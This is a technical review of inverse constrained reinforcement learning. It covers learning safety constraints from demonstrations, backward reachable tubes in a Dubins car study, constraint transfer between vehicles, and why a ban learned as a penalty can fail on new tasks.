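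To test the theorem, Qadri and colleagues simulated a variant of the Dubins car, a simple model of a vehicle that moves in the direction it is facing. The car had to drive from a start to a goal without hitting a circular obstacle of radius 1. The controller set the car's turning rate and an adjustment added to its base forward speed of 0.6. A disturbance could push the car at up to 0.6 along each axis.

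The agile car could choose any adjustment and turning rate from −1.5 to 1.5, and the less agile car any from −0.7 to 0.7. The agile car can reverse at 0.9, so it can hold its position near the obstacle against a push of 0.6. The less agile car can reverse at only 0.1, so the same push drives it forward at 0.5 while it tries to turn around.

We can calculate the room each car needs when it faces a flat wall and the disturbance pushes it straight ahead. The agile car needs none, while the less agile car needs about 1.4, which is more than the radius of the round obstacle. The less agile car may need less room in front of the round obstacle because it can slip past the side.

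The experts learned to drive with full knowledge of the obstacle. The constraint learner received only their demonstrations and used the multi-task algorithm of Kim and colleagues. One version of the paper describes about 150 start and goal pairs, and another about 200. The learned constraint could depend on position and heading, and its output ranged from −1 to 1. The researchers counted states with an output above 0.6 as unsafe.

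They computed the true tubes separately on a grid of 200 × 200 × 200 positions and headings, or 8 million states. The solver begins with each state's distance from the obstacle, counted as negative inside the obstacle. It then works backward to find the smallest distance the car can guarantee for the rest of time under the worst disturbance. The states where this value is negative form the tube.

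The less agile car had the larger tube and the larger learned constraint, and each car's learned constraint resembled its tube. The obstacle was the same for both cars, so its shape alone can't explain the difference. Gaps in the demonstrations might explain part of it, since a less agile expert may also keep its distance for other reasons. The researchers attribute the classification errors to limited coverage.

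The classification scores are harder to interpret. In the version with 150 tasks, the researchers use them as evidence that the learner found the tubes, but according to the caption, the scores were measured against the true failure set. This makes little difference for the agile car, because its tube and failure set are nearly the same. For the less agile car, a constraint that closely matched the failure set would be evidence against the theorem. Comparing the learned shapes with the computed tubes therefore gives better evidence than the scores.

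The results also explain why researchers could overlook the distinction. Earlier experiments often used agile simulated robots, which can escape from almost any state outside the failure set. With such a robot, a learner that finds the tube appears to have found the failure set.

### Moving the constraint to another vehicle

*Robust Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Model Misspecification* (2024) shows that inferred constraints can become unreliable and cause unsafe movements when the training and deployment environments differ. For a learned tube, the consequences depend on which vehicle supplied the demonstrations and how the new vehicle uses the constraint.

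Suppose a constraint is learned from demonstrations by the car with weak brakes and then applied to the car with strong brakes. At 10 m/s, the car with strong brakes must stay 20 m from the wall, although it could stop within 10 m. At any distance, it may drive only 71% as fast as it safely could. It is safe but wastes time, and if it starts 15 m from the wall at 10 m/s, no policy satisfies the constraint. Qadri and colleagues similarly expect an agile vehicle to take unnecessarily long paths under a less agile vehicle's constraint.

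Conversely, they expect the agile car's constraint to be dangerous for the less agile car. The shapes of the two learned sets show that this constraint leaves out many states that are unsafe for the less agile car. They warn that the less agile car will probably enter these states during exploration and end up in the failure set.

This is correct for a controller that treats the constraint as a complete list of states to avoid and reacts only at its edge. With such a controller, a car with weak brakes that uses the other car's tube would start braking at 10 m and hit the wall at about 7 m/s. The filter described by Oh and colleagues could not work with this tube either, because it must always have a safe action to substitute, and a car with weak brakes has no safe action at the edge of the tube.

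A controller that plans ahead doesn't have this problem. Let F be the failure set, and let T be the tube of the stronger vehicle. Assume that both vehicles face the same disturbances and that the stronger one can do everything the weaker one can. Suppose the weaker vehicle has a plan that avoids F forever. The stronger vehicle could carry out the rest of this plan from any state on it, so the plan never enters T. Conversely, any plan that avoids T also avoids F, because T contains F.

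The weaker vehicle therefore has the same permissible policies whether the rule is to avoid F or to avoid T. If it computes its own tube with T as the failure set, it gets the same tube as it would from the wall. The car with weak brakes starts braking 20 m from the wall in both cases. From then on, its distance from the wall is always twice what the car with strong brakes would need to stop, so it stays outside that car's tube until it stops.

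The proof shows that a less agile vehicle doesn't become over-cautious when a moderately agile one supplies the constraint, even though the supplied tube already includes a safety margin and the less agile vehicle would seem to add its own on top. This holds provided that the weaker vehicle's controls are a subset of the stronger one's. The less agile Dubins car satisfies this condition because its range from −0.7 to 0.7 lies within the range from −1.5 to 1.5, and the rest of its dynamics are the same.

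The margins do add up if the constraint leaves out the speed. Suppose the experts with strong brakes always drove at 10 m/s and turned away 10 m from the wall. A learner might conclude that being within 10 m is forbidden at any speed. A car with weak brakes would then start braking 30 m from the wall and stop 10 m short of it. The constraint can also be too cautious if each vehicle can do something the other can't. A truck that brakes badly but can swerve may be safe in states that are in the tube of a tram with better brakes. If the truck treats the tram's tube as a set of failures, it will avoid some safe maneuvers.

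A tube from another vehicle can therefore lower a perfect planner's reward but can't make it crash, because the tube always contains the failure set. This is consistent with Yue and colleagues' finding that transferring constraints can reduce the safety problems that come from transferring a correction to the reward. A learner that trains by trial and error is less protected, because it may hit the wall many times before it learns that it must brake 20 m away.

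### Getting back to the wall

Qadri and colleagues hope to recover the true failure set by intersecting the constraints learned from several vehicles. Each vehicle's backward reachable tube includes the wall, but the margin in front of the wall varies with the vehicle's dynamics.

How much this helps depends on how the vehicles differ. The tube of the car with strong brakes lies inside the tube of the car with weak brakes, so the intersection is just the smaller tube, and the car with weak brakes contributes nothing. Even a car that could brake at 50 m/s² would need 1 m to stop from 10 m/s, so the intersection would still be larger than the wall. Vehicles with different strengths are more useful, because if one brakes well and another swerves well, each can escape from some states in the other's tube.

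But the intersection can be useful even if it doesn't equal the failure set. By the same proof as before, it gives the right policies for any vehicle whose abilities don't exceed those of at least one demonstrating vehicle, as long as the new vehicle plans ahead. For example, a car that can brake at 4 m/s² does as well with the constraint learned from the two original cars as it would with the failure set. Only a vehicle with abilities that none of the demonstrators had would be too cautious.

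Errors in the learned constraints are a more serious problem. Intersection is effective at removing false bans, since a harmless state remains forbidden only if every constraint wrongly forbids it. But it also makes missing part of the obstacle more likely, because that part is treated as safe if even one constraint misses it. If five constraints each miss a particular part of the obstacle with an independent probability of 5%, their intersection misses it with a probability of 23%.

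Rewards have a similar problem. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports that a reward learned under a single set of dynamics is biased, and that the bias grows with the diversity of the dynamics in which the reward must work.

An observer who knows the dynamics can try to separate their effects from the constraint directly. The integer program of Chou and colleagues can do this because the true failure set is one of the explanations it searches over. Any cell it proves unsafe is therefore in the failure set and remains forbidden for every vehicle.

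The optimality conditions that Zhang and colleagues use also separate the constraint from the effect of the dynamics. The constraint's multipliers can be positive only where the expert driver is at the constraint's boundary. The multipliers for the dynamics carry the boundary's effect back to the earlier moments when the driver has to brake. In principle, the method can therefore place the constraint at the wall and still account for the driver slowing down long before reaching it.

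This requires a good model of the vehicle, and the researchers also analyze how errors in the model distort the recovered constraint. In the braking example, suppose an observer watches the car, traveling at 10 m/s, start to brake as late as possible and tries to work out where the wall is. If the observer thinks the car can brake at only 4 m/s² when it can brake at 5, they will estimate that the wall is 12.5 m away instead of 10. A vehicle that relied on this estimate could plan to stop 2.5 m past the front of the real wall.

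Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Safety Filtering*, apply similar backward reasoning to groups of robots. Each robot has a filter that corrects unsafe actions, and the others infer its constraints from its corrected actions while all the robots are moving. The researchers give conditions under which this is possible and prove that the inference converges. They tested the method in simulations and on four-legged robots.

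### When the tube is the right answer

Sometimes a designer wants the tube and has no need for the failure set. One example is a control barrier function, which a safety filter uses to decide how much to change a controller's proposed action. The function B is positive at safe states, and at each state x the vehicle must have a control u that satisfies

dB/dt ≥ −α(B)

Here α is an increasing function that is zero when B is zero. The condition allows B to fall, but only slowly when it is close to zero, so if B starts positive, it never becomes negative. The filter outputs the permissible control closest to the controller's original output.

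For the braking car, a suitable function is the distance to the wall minus the stopping distance:

B = d − v²/2a

Under full braking, the two terms shrink at the same rate and B stays constant. If the car coasts, B falls at rate v. With α(B) = B and strong brakes, the filter lets the car coast at 10 m/s until it is 20 m from the wall, then requires it to brake gradually harder.

A function that was positive everywhere outside the wall would be useless to the filter, because a car 1 m from the wall at 10 m/s will hit it whatever control is applied. Training a barrier function therefore requires labels that mark the whole tube as unsafe. By Theorem 4.2, an ideal constraint learner produces these labels.

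*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, from October 2025, applies this idea. The method needs safe demonstrations, the system's dynamics and a reference controller that pursues the goal but ignores safety. It simulates the reference controller and uses the current constraint to label the visited states safe or unsafe. It trains a barrier function on these labels and simulates the controller again with the resulting filter. Then it updates the constraint to distinguish the filtered trajectories from the expert's, and repeats the process.

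To save time, the researchers usually trained the barrier function only in the last round. In earlier rounds, they searched a grid of controls and, among those that did not lead to a forbidden state, picked the one closest to the reference controller's choice.

They tested the method on four simulated systems. One was a point robot that could stop instantly, so its tube was the same as its failure set. The others were an inverted pendulum, a Dubins car with a fixed speed, and a quadrotor that had to avoid the ground. They compared the method with barrier functions trained on the true safety labels and with ROCBF, an earlier method that treats states at the edge of the demonstrated region as unsafe. In each cell of the table, the first number is the percentage of runs with a collision, and the second is the percentage that reached the goal.

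| System | Learned constraint | True labels | ROCBF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot | 0 / 80.6 | 0 / 86.2 | 0 / 9.8 |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.2 / 99.8 | 0.6 / 99.4 | 5.0 / 95.0 |
| Dubins car | 1.8 / 97.6 | 0.3 / 99.6 | 69.3 / 6.4 |
| Quadrotor | 17.1 / 77.2 | 1.5 / 98.0 | 75.0 / 0 |

The learned constraint did much better than ROCBF on every system except the pendulum, where both did well. It also outperformed iDBF, which treats the results of actions the expert would be unlikely to take as unsafe. With iDBF, the quadrotor crashed in 65.7% of runs. The researchers call their results comparable to those with the true labels, which is fair for the pendulum and roughly fair for the point robot and the car. But the quadrotor crashed about eleven times as often with the learned constraint as with the true labels.

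The shortcut caused part of the quadrotor's problem. When the researchers trained the barrier function in every round, the collision rate fell to 9.3% and the success rate rose to 87.6%, though training took about 25% longer. The grid search had probably been too coarse for a system with so many state variables.

Coverage was a limitation here too. The point robot's experts drove mostly near the obstacle, so the learned constraint also marked regions far from the obstacle as unsafe. The researchers note that the constraint will also be too cautious if the expert departs from the reference controller for reasons unrelated to safety.

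The results were also very sensitive to the cutoff for calling a state unsafe, which the researchers set at 0.6 for the point robot and the quadrotor, 0.4 for the car and 0.3 for the pendulum. They recommend trying several values and choosing the one that does best on validation data. Comparing values in a simulation only requires counting collisions, but the method is meant for cases where nobody can specify the failure set, so a designer would need another way to recognize a failure.

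## The claim that learning constraints is ordinary inverse reinforcement learning

Most constraint learners have to solve a CMDP in every round of training. Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024), in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this is unnecessary. An observer who knows the task reward can use ordinary IRL to learn a cost to subtract from that reward. They claim that this cost can still serve as a constraint in later tasks.

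The intended applications are systems like power networks, which human operators already run safely but perhaps not very efficiently. A new controller should follow the operators' unwritten safety rules but earn more reward than they do. Imitation would preserve the rules, but it generally can't outperform the operators.

### From three nested optimizations to two

The single-task game of Kim and colleagues has three nested optimizations, with the policy innermost, then the multiplier λ, then the cost function c. If the two outer loops took ten rounds each, the learner would have to train a policy 100 times. The game is

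max over c in C, max over λ ≥ 0, min over π, of J(π_E, r − λc) − J(π, r − λc)

The two maximizations are next to each other, and λ and c appear only as the product λc. For the lawn robot, a cost of 0.5 per step on the lawn with a multiplier of 2 has the same effect as a cost of 1 with a multiplier of 1. Suppose the class C is closed under positive scaling, which means that it contains every positive multiple of each of its members. The learner can then drop λ and let c set the size of the penalty:

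max over c in C, min over π, of J(π_E, r − c) − J(π, r − c)

This is the usual IRL game, except that part of the reward is already known. If the outer loop takes ten rounds, the learner now trains only ten policies.

The first part of the paper's Theorem 4.1 states that the two games have the same value if C is a convex cone. The proof uses only the scaling property. Fixing λ at 1 takes options away from the constraint player, so the value of the smaller game can't be higher. It can't be lower either, because the player can replace any pair of c and λ with the single cost λc.

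The same argument shows that the solutions match. A cost that is optimal in the smaller game is optimal in the larger one with λ = 1, and any optimal pair (c, λ) in the larger game gives an optimal cost λc in the smaller one. On a class that satisfies the condition, the learner can therefore explain the expert no better with the multiplier than without it.

### When the problem becomes exactly IRL

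The second part of the theorem is that any solution of the IRL game also solves the ICL game. It requires the stronger condition that the rewards and costs form a single vector space. Each reward or cost is a weighted sum of the same features, and the weights can be any real numbers, so a "cost" may also be a bonus.

Under this condition, the total reward r − c can be any reward in the space, so knowing r doesn't rule any out. The learner can run ordinary IRL to find a total reward that explains the expert's behavior, then subtract it from r to get a cost.

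The proof first describes each policy by its expected total of every feature. In the IRL game, the policy player commits first and the reward player responds, while in the reduced ICL game the constraint player commits first. By Sion's minimax theorem, the order of play doesn't affect the value if, among other conditions, the set of possible feature totals is convex and compact. The proof then uses the first part of Theorem 4.1 to restore the multiplier.

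Two steps in this proof need repair. First, it cites *The Value Function Polytope in Reinforcement Learning* (Dadashi et al., 2019) to show that the feature totals form a convex set, but that paper describes the space of value functions as "in general not convex". Second, the proof treats each feature separately and then combines the results, which allows impossible combinations. For example, a robot can spend nearly all its time on the path or nearly all of it on the lawn, but not both. The conclusion still holds if the learner can use every randomized policy, because occupancy measures then form a convex and compact set and the feature totals are linear in them.

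The last line is also a problem because it shows only that the two games have the same value. Suppose the policy player copies the lawn robot exactly. The expert's lead is then zero whatever the cost, so even a cost of zero attains the value of the IRL game. But a cost of zero doesn't solve the ICL game, because a learner with no cost goes straight to the lawn and earns 1.9, while the expert earns 1.45. The theorem is correct if a solution means an equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing its choice. A cost of 1 per step on the lawn meets this condition, since every policy then nets exactly 1 and the learner gains nothing by switching from the expert's policy.

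Even an equilibrium may give a useless constraint. Setting c = r makes the net reward zero everywhere, which fits any expert. On the nine-cell grid, this cost is −1 per step. With the expert's own cost of −4 as the budget, the constraint would only require a trip to take at least four steps. A robot could satisfy it by stepping up, stepping back down and then taking the forbidden shortcut. The experiments avoid this solution by using maximum entropy IRL, because with its entropy bonus, a net reward of zero fits only an expert that acts at random.

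### Where the conditions fail

Many constraint learners use a classifier whose output is between 0 and 1. Doubling an output of 0.8 gives 1.6, so the class of such functions isn't closed under scaling. On the nine-cell grid, the forbidden shortcut takes two steps and the permitted route takes four. Adding a penalty of at most 1 brings the shortcut's total to at most 3, so the learner keeps taking it. Multiplying a penalty of 1 by more than 2 makes the permitted route the better choice. *Lane-Following with Simple ICRL*, a follow-up to the paper, therefore rules out bounded output functions. A designer can also extend the class to include all positive multiples of its members, and the theorem then applies.

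That extension loses the guarantee Kim and colleagues prove for their learner, that it becomes nearly as safe as the expert. Their proof needs a compact class of costs, and theirs lie between −1 and 1, but a class that contains even one nonzero cost can't be both bounded and closed under scaling. Hugessen and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that learners with large neural networks often don't satisfy the guarantee's assumptions anyway. This is a reasonable defense of the method in practice, though it leaves the simpler learner without a proof of safety.

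The reduction also doesn't extend to several tasks that share a budgeted constraint. The lawn robot's multiplier is 1 when the lawn's reward is 2 and 4 when the reward is 5, so no single cost works for both. Kim and colleagues say that simply running IRL on the combined demonstrations isn't enough because each task needs a different scale.

Hugessen and colleagues' own basic version, IRL-Base, breaks the scaling condition by clipping the learned cost to between 0 and 20. They argue that this does little harm because they also rescale the rewards, which should limit how large a cost the learner needs. That is plausible when a robot incurs the cost at every step it spends in a forbidden area, but less so when it can cross a thin barrier in a single step. With the paper's discount factor of 0.99, reaching a place where the reward is 1 higher at every step forever is worth up to 99, so a cost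 of 20 would not stop the robot from crossing.

Their improved version, IRL-Plus, replaces clipping with a leaky ReLU, a function that leaves positive outputs unchanged and shrinks negative ones, so the cost can grow without limit. But the training objective also penalizes the squared cost of the expert's behavior to keep that cost close to zero. This penalty depends on the scale of the cost, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover this version either.

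### Tests on five simulated robots

The experiments use five simulated robots from *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Each robot has a limit on its position along the x-axis, chosen so that exceeding it brings more reward. The pendulum, for example, gets more reward on the left but must not go too far left.

The comparison includes two methods from the benchmark. MECL is a Lagrangian method that learns a constraint and adjusts a multiplier to enforce it. GACL is an adversarial method that adds the logarithm of a classifier's output to the reward, so an output near zero becomes a very large penalty. GACL is already a simple form of IRL. The table shows how often each method broke the limit in the benchmark's own tests. It also includes VICRL, a Lagrangian method that learns a probability distribution over constraints.

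| Robot | Permitted x-position | MECL | GACL | VICRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah | at least −3 | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Ant | at least −3 | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Walker | at least −3 | 19% | 0% | 7% |
| Swimmer | at most 0.5 | 88% | 42% | 59% |
| Pendulum | at least −0.015 | 73% | 100% | 39% |

Hugessen and colleagues reran MECL and GACL with the benchmark's code and settings. They trained each version of their own method for 5 million steps with five random seeds and averaged performance over the last 50 test episodes. They measured the share of episodes with at least one violation and the feasible reward, which is the reward a robot collects before its first violation. They summarized the runs with the mean, the median, the interquartile mean (the average of the middle half) and the average shortfall from a target score.

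IRL-Base generally earned more feasible reward than MECL, though the difference wasn't always statistically significant. IRL-Plus earned significantly more than MECL on all four statistics. Both methods had significantly lower violation rates than MECL on three of the four. IRL-Plus also beat GACL on nearly every measure except the median.

The results for individual robots are less clear. For three of the five, at least one version of the new method earned clearly more feasible reward than MECL with a similar violation rate. For the other two, the confidence intervals overlapped on both measures. Testing several versions also makes it more likely that at least one will come out ahead by chance.

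The comparison leaves out VICRL because that method adds Bayesian inference. In the benchmark, VICRL earned significantly more feasible reward than MECL on four of the five robots, and MECL did better on the fifth, Walker. Outperforming MECL therefore does not show that IRL outperforms the best constrained methods.

The tasks also favor a method that learns penalties. Most of the constraints ban part of the x-axis, and the standard demonstrations contain no violations. Any large enough penalty keeps a robot out of the banned region. No task has an expert that, like the lawn robot, deliberately uses part of a budget, so the experiments don't test the case where a penalty and a constraint differ most.

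### What made the difference

Of the three differences between IRL-Plus and IRL-Base, replacing clipping with the leaky ReLU and the squared-cost term had the largest effect. It significantly increased feasible reward on three of the four statistics, with the biggest gain on Walker. Violations rose slightly, but not significantly. Clipping can slow learning because a network gets no training signal from an output outside the permitted range.

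The other two changes concern how the policy learns. A critic is a network that estimates future reward, and IRL-Plus has separate critics for the known reward and the learned cost:

Q(s, a) = Q_reward(s, a) − Q_cost(s, a)

The task reward stays the same throughout training, so its critic can keep improving while the cost critic adjusts to a changing cost. IRL-Plus also periodically resets the last layer of the cost critic, because networks can become less able to learn as training goes on. Neither change helped on its own, but together they gave a slight improvement overall, most noticeably for the pendulum and Half Cheetah.

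Hugessen and colleagues also trained on Half Cheetah datasets in which 20%, 50% or 80% of the expert trajectories were unsafe. MECL had been the benchmark's most robust method on such data, so the Lagrangian approach had a chance to show an advantage here. IRL-Plus earned more feasible reward than MECL on all three datasets, but the difference was significant only on the 20% dataset. Both had violation rates near zero. GACL earned no feasible reward.

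They conclude from the comparison that IRL can be competitive, but not that it is better in every case. Results varied a lot between seeds, especially for individual robots. Their method also trains policies with soft actor-critic (SAC), while the benchmark's versions of MECL and GACL use proximal policy optimization (PPO), so some of the improvement may come from this change. They tried to rule this out by building a Lagrangian method with SAC, but none of the six combinations of learning rates they tested worked consistently well. An earlier SAC implementation by Kim and colleagues had relied on extra techniques that this one didn't use.

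The case for simplicity is stronger. The only setting tuned for each robot was the cost function's learning rate, and only two values were tried, whereas earlier methods had many settings that differed between environments.

### Reusing the cost as a constraint

IRL learns a reward correction, a term that makes the expert optimal without any explicit constraint. Yue and colleagues warn that such a correction may not keep a policy safe in a new environment. Hugessen and colleagues instead propose taking the learned cost out of the reward, using it as the constraint in a new CMDP, and letting the solver find a new multiplier for the new task. They argue that transfer loses nothing because IRL and ICL learn the same function up to a positive multiple.

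This works in the two-action example. With the right entropy bonus, IRL finds a cost of 0.90 for the second action, which is the multiplier of the 75% limit. If the action's reward then rises from 2 to 4, the new agent's behavior depends on how it uses the cost and, if it uses the cost as a constraint, on the budget.

| Use of the learned cost | Share of second action |
|---|---|
| Fixed penalty of 0.90 | 96% |
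| Constraint with a budget of 0.75 | 83% |
| Constraint with a budget of 0.68 | 75% |
| Constraint with a budget of 0 | 0% |

Only the third row is right. A budget of 0.75 would be correct if each use of the action cost 1, but IRL has changed the units by absorbing the multiplier. The correct budget is the expert's own cost under the learned function, 0.75 × 0.90, or about 0.68. This budget adjusts to the scale of the cost.

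Hugessen and colleagues mention the new multiplier but don't say what the new budget should be. The reduced game has no separate budget because it always compares the learner with the expert. This comparison implies a budget equal to the expert's cost, the same choice that Kim and colleagues make for a single task.

With that budget, the claim holds more generally for a new reward under the same dynamics. Suppose the expert has a known entropy bonus and a single active constraint. By Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's formula, exact IRL recovers the true cost times its multiplier, plus a shaping term. This term cancels when we compare a policy's total cost with the expert's, which leaves the true constraint. Under new dynamics, the shaping term may not cancel.

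If costs are never negative, the budget for a ban should be zero. But a leaky ReLU can produce slightly negative costs, and a CMDP normally limits only the total. A thousand safe steps that each cost −0.01 would offset a violation that costs 10. A designer could avoid this by setting negative costs to zero before reusing the function.

The two games' sets of solutions are the same "up to a positive multiple", but two training runs may end at different solutions. On the nine-cell grid, one run might put a cost on the bottom-center cell alone, and another on every cell the expert didn't visit. ICL has the same ambiguity, so the reduction doesn't make it worse. The claim of lossless transfer is best read as a comparison with single-task ICL, and it doesn't mean that the learned constraint is the true one.

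### Has anyone tested the transfer?

None of the paper's experiments tests this claim. The researchers train each policy together with its cost and evaluate it on the same task. A direct test would freeze the learned cost, change the reward, choose a budget and train a new policy, then do the same with a cost learned by a Lagrangian method.

*Lane-Following with Simple ICRL* applies the method to Duckietown, a small-scale environment for self-driving robots. The known reward is for speed, and the learner must infer the rule of staying in the right-hand lane. The expert is a steering program with access to the exact positions of the robot and the lanes. The researchers trained each method for 4 million steps with three seeds, then tested it for 50 episodes.

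A policy trained only for speed drove well but often left its lane. Adding the learned cost nearly doubled the time in the correct lane on a large loop, although the robot still left the lane at times. Two other policies, one trained on a hand-designed reward and one trained by IRL without the speed reward, mostly stayed in their lane but hardly moved forward. These results support learning only the part of the reward that nobody has written down.

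The researchers then put the best policy from a small simulated loop on a real robot, and it made a few successful turns around a matching track. The policy could therefore cope with some change in dynamics, but the experiment doesn't test the transfer claim because they didn't train a new policy with the learned cost.

Two papers that use other methods come closer to testing whether a cost learned by ordinary IRL transfers as well as one learned with a separate multiplier, but neither makes that comparison. *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Baert et al., 2025) evaluates a learned cost partly by how well it transfers to other agents. *ILCL* uses its learned logical constraints to train new policies for new scenarios.

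No independent replication of the robot experiments seems to have appeared by December 2026. In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues cited the method as one of those that learn by exploring the environment, which can be costly or unsafe. Hugessen and colleagues had suggested avoiding this by borrowing techniques from offline IRL to learn constraints entirely from recorded data, but they left this to future work.

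## When a prohibition is learned as a price: failures on new tasks

A learner can reuse a learned cost on a new task in two ways. It can subtract the cost from the new reward, which turns the cost into a price, or it can rule out policies whose total cost exceeds a budget. Both reproduce the expert's behavior on the old task, but they can produce very different behavior when the reward changes.

Suppose an agent without an entropy bonus either runs a noisy pump or leaves it off at each step. It may run the pump at most half the time. Leaving it off earns nothing, and running it earns 1 per step in one task and 2 in another. In both tasks the agent does best to run the pump exactly half the time. If a fixed penalty for each step of running the pump replaced the limit, the agent would always run it when the penalty was below the reward, never run it when the penalty was above the reward, and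 be indifferent when the two were equal.

| Rule | Running the pump earns 1 | Running the pump earns 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Limit of one half | half the time | half the time |
| Penalty of 1 | indifferent | always |
| Penalty of 1.5 | never | always |
| Penalty of 2 | never | indifferent |

Running the pump half the time is optimal in the first task only if the penalty is 1, and in the second only if it is 2. With a penalty of 1.5, the agent earns nothing in the first task and runs the pump twice as much as allowed in the second.

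As in the earlier two-action example, even the right penalty leaves the agent indifferent between running the pump all the time and running it half the time.

### Two impossibility results

Lindner and colleagues prove a proposition about each of these problems, using an example with one state, two actions and two constraints. Each constraint limits a different action to at most half the time, so the only permissible policy is to choose each action with equal probability.

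An IRL algorithm given the coin tosses has to find a reward that makes them optimal, so both actions must earn the same. Always taking the first action is then also optimal, but it breaks a constraint. Proposition 1 therefore shows that in some CMDPs, every reward IRL could return has unsafe optimal policies, but not that a learner will choose one of them.

Proposition 2 gives an example in which no single penalty makes the expert's behavior optimal in both of two tasks, even if the learner knows both rewards. In the first task, actions A and B both earn 1. In the second, A earns 0 and B earns 1. The expert must choose between them by coin toss in both tasks. For this to be optimal, the penalties for A and B would have to be equal in the first task, but B's would have to be 1 larger than A's in the second.

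An entropy bonus solves the first problem but not the second. If both actions earn the same, an entropy-regularized agent has only one optimal policy, which is to toss a fair coin. But that policy is optimal only if the net rewards are equal, so Proposition 2 still holds. The pump agent would also need the same penalties of 1 and 2, because the bonus peaks at a probability of one half and favors neither action there.

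Lindner and colleagues tested one IRL method in gridworlds under the conditions of Proposition 2. The method was given the true rewards but had to add the same penalty to all of them, and it produced unsafe policies.

### A separate multiplier for each task

Kim and colleagues reply to Proposition 2 in a footnote to *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*. Their method scales the learned constraint differently for each task, so the proposition doesn't apply to it. For the pump, they could use a penalty of 1 for each step it runs, with a multiplier of 1 in the first task and 2 in the second.

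The reply is correct, but it works only because the method keeps a budget. If a new task gives a reward of 5 for running the pump, the right multiplier is 5. The learner can't infer this from the old tasks, so it has to use the budget to find it. The learner therefore carries over a constraint from the old tasks and finds a new multiplier for each new task.

Indifference at the right multiplier is still a problem without an entropy bonus. The constrained solver that Kim and colleagues describe avoids this by returning a random mixture of the policies from all its rounds. Suppose it starts with a multiplier of zero in the task with a reward of 2, and after each round adds 0.1 times the amount by which the cost exceeds the limit. For the first 40 rounds, the best policy is to run the pump all the time, and the multiplier climbs to 2. After that, the policy alternates between always running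 the pump and never running it. The mixture runs the pump about 52% of the time after 1,000 rounds and 50.2% after 10,000. Any single policy from the later rounds would either break the limit or leave the pump off.

### A ban learned as a penalty of 3

Now suppose the agent is forbidden to run the pump at all. Demonstrations from the tasks with rewards of 1 and 2 for running it fit any penalty above 2, and a learner might choose 3. The agent would then net −2 for running the pump in the first task and −1 in the second, so it would leave the pump off in both. In a task with a reward of 5, it would net 2 and run the pump at every step. A penalty of 10 or 100 would have kept the pump off, but the learner had no reason to prefer either because the demonstrations fit all three penalties equally well.

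A single penalty can enforce a ban in every future task if it is larger than anything the agent could gain by breaking the ban. For the pump, where a choice has no later effects, a penalty above 5 is enough if no task gives a reward above 5. In general, if rewards always lie between 0 and R, the agent can gain at most R/(1 − γ) from a violation, which is the value of receiving R at every step forever. With R = 5 and γ = 0.9, a penalty above 50 deters every violation, as long as the agent always has a permissible way to continue.

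Choosing a penalty large enough to enforce a ban requires an upper limit on future rewards, which the demonstrations don't provide. The penalty must also apply whenever the agent takes the forbidden action. If it applies only when the agent ends up in a forbidden area, and an action leads there one time in ten, the penalty has to be about ten times as large to deter that action. An agent with an entropy bonus would still break the ban occasionally. Large penalties can also make the learning signal noisier and the agent too cautious, according to *CSPO* (2026), which proposes a training method for safe reinforcement learning.

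For a budget, no fixed charge per use works across tasks, but a charge on the excess over the budget can. Let p be the share of time the pump runs and r the reward for running it. If the agent maximizes

r p − ρ max(0, p − 0.5)

then its best choice is exactly one half whenever ρ is greater than r. A coefficient of 3 is therefore right for both of the original tasks, though it fails when the pump pays 5. The shape of the charge matters too. If the excess is squared, the best choice is p = 0.5 + r/(2ρ), so in the task that pays 2 the agent runs the pump 60% of the time with ρ = 10 and 51% with ρ = 100. As *CSPO* explains, smooth penalties such as the square typically match the constrained problem only as the coefficient goes to infinity. A finite coefficient can be exact only for certain penalties with a kink, and only under further conditions.

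A penalty for exceeding the pump's budget depends on how often the agent runs the pump overall, so it is not a reward in the usual sense. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) can't learn this penalty because it assigns a number to each state and action. The learner would also need to know the budget.

### Learning a correction to the reward

Yue and colleagues compare constraint learning with inverse reward correction. Given a known reward r, a reward correction Δr is any function of state and action that makes the expert optimal for r + Δr without a constraint. Because Δr is kept separate from r, the learner can add it to a new reward r′. Ordinary IRL learns the whole sum, which makes little sense in a new task because it includes the old task's reward.

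The paper's first result concerns how much data each method needs. The learner can query any state and action, and each query returns a next state and an action chosen by the expert. From these, it estimates the dynamics and the expert's policy, then works out every correction, or every cost function, that would explain the expert. Its error is the largest distance from any member of the true set or the estimated set to the nearest member of the other. Leaving out logarithms, the following numbers of queries are enough for an error of ε:

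Reward correction: 4γ²R²SA / [(1 − γ)⁴ε²]

Constraint: γ²σ²SA / [(1 − γ)⁶ε²]

Here S and A are the numbers of states and actions, R is the largest reward, and σ depends on the costs and rewards. The bound for constraints has an extra factor of 1/(1 − γ)², which is 100 when γ is 0.9. The researchers attribute this factor to having to estimate which avoided actions would have earned more than the expert's.

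On their poster, Yue and colleagues summarize this by saying that reward correction learns faster, but the theorems don't prove it. Each bound is a number of queries that is enough, and the constraint learner may need far fewer. To prove a gap, they would need a lower bound showing that constraint learning always takes more queries than are enough for reward correction, and the paper doesn't have one.

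The ratio of the two bounds also isn't always 1/(1 − γ)², because σ depends on the smallest nonzero reward advantage. If some avoided action is only slightly better or worse than the expert's, σ is very large and the ratio is much greater. If every nonzero advantage is as large as possible, about R/(1 − γ), σ shrinks in proportion to 1 − γ and the extra factor cancels. The experiments are better evidence of a difference in speed. In four gridworlds, reward correction settled on the expert's reward and cost in fewer rounds than constraint learning.

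### A correction that stops working

Yue and colleagues illustrate the danger of transfer with two paths. The first has a reward of 2 but goes through a forbidden state, and the second has a reward of 1. The expert takes the second path. A correction of −1.1 in the forbidden state explains this choice, since it lowers the first path's total to 0.9. If the rewards change slightly, to 2.1 and 0.9, the same correction leaves the first path with a total of 1.0, so the path through the forbidden state becomes the better one.

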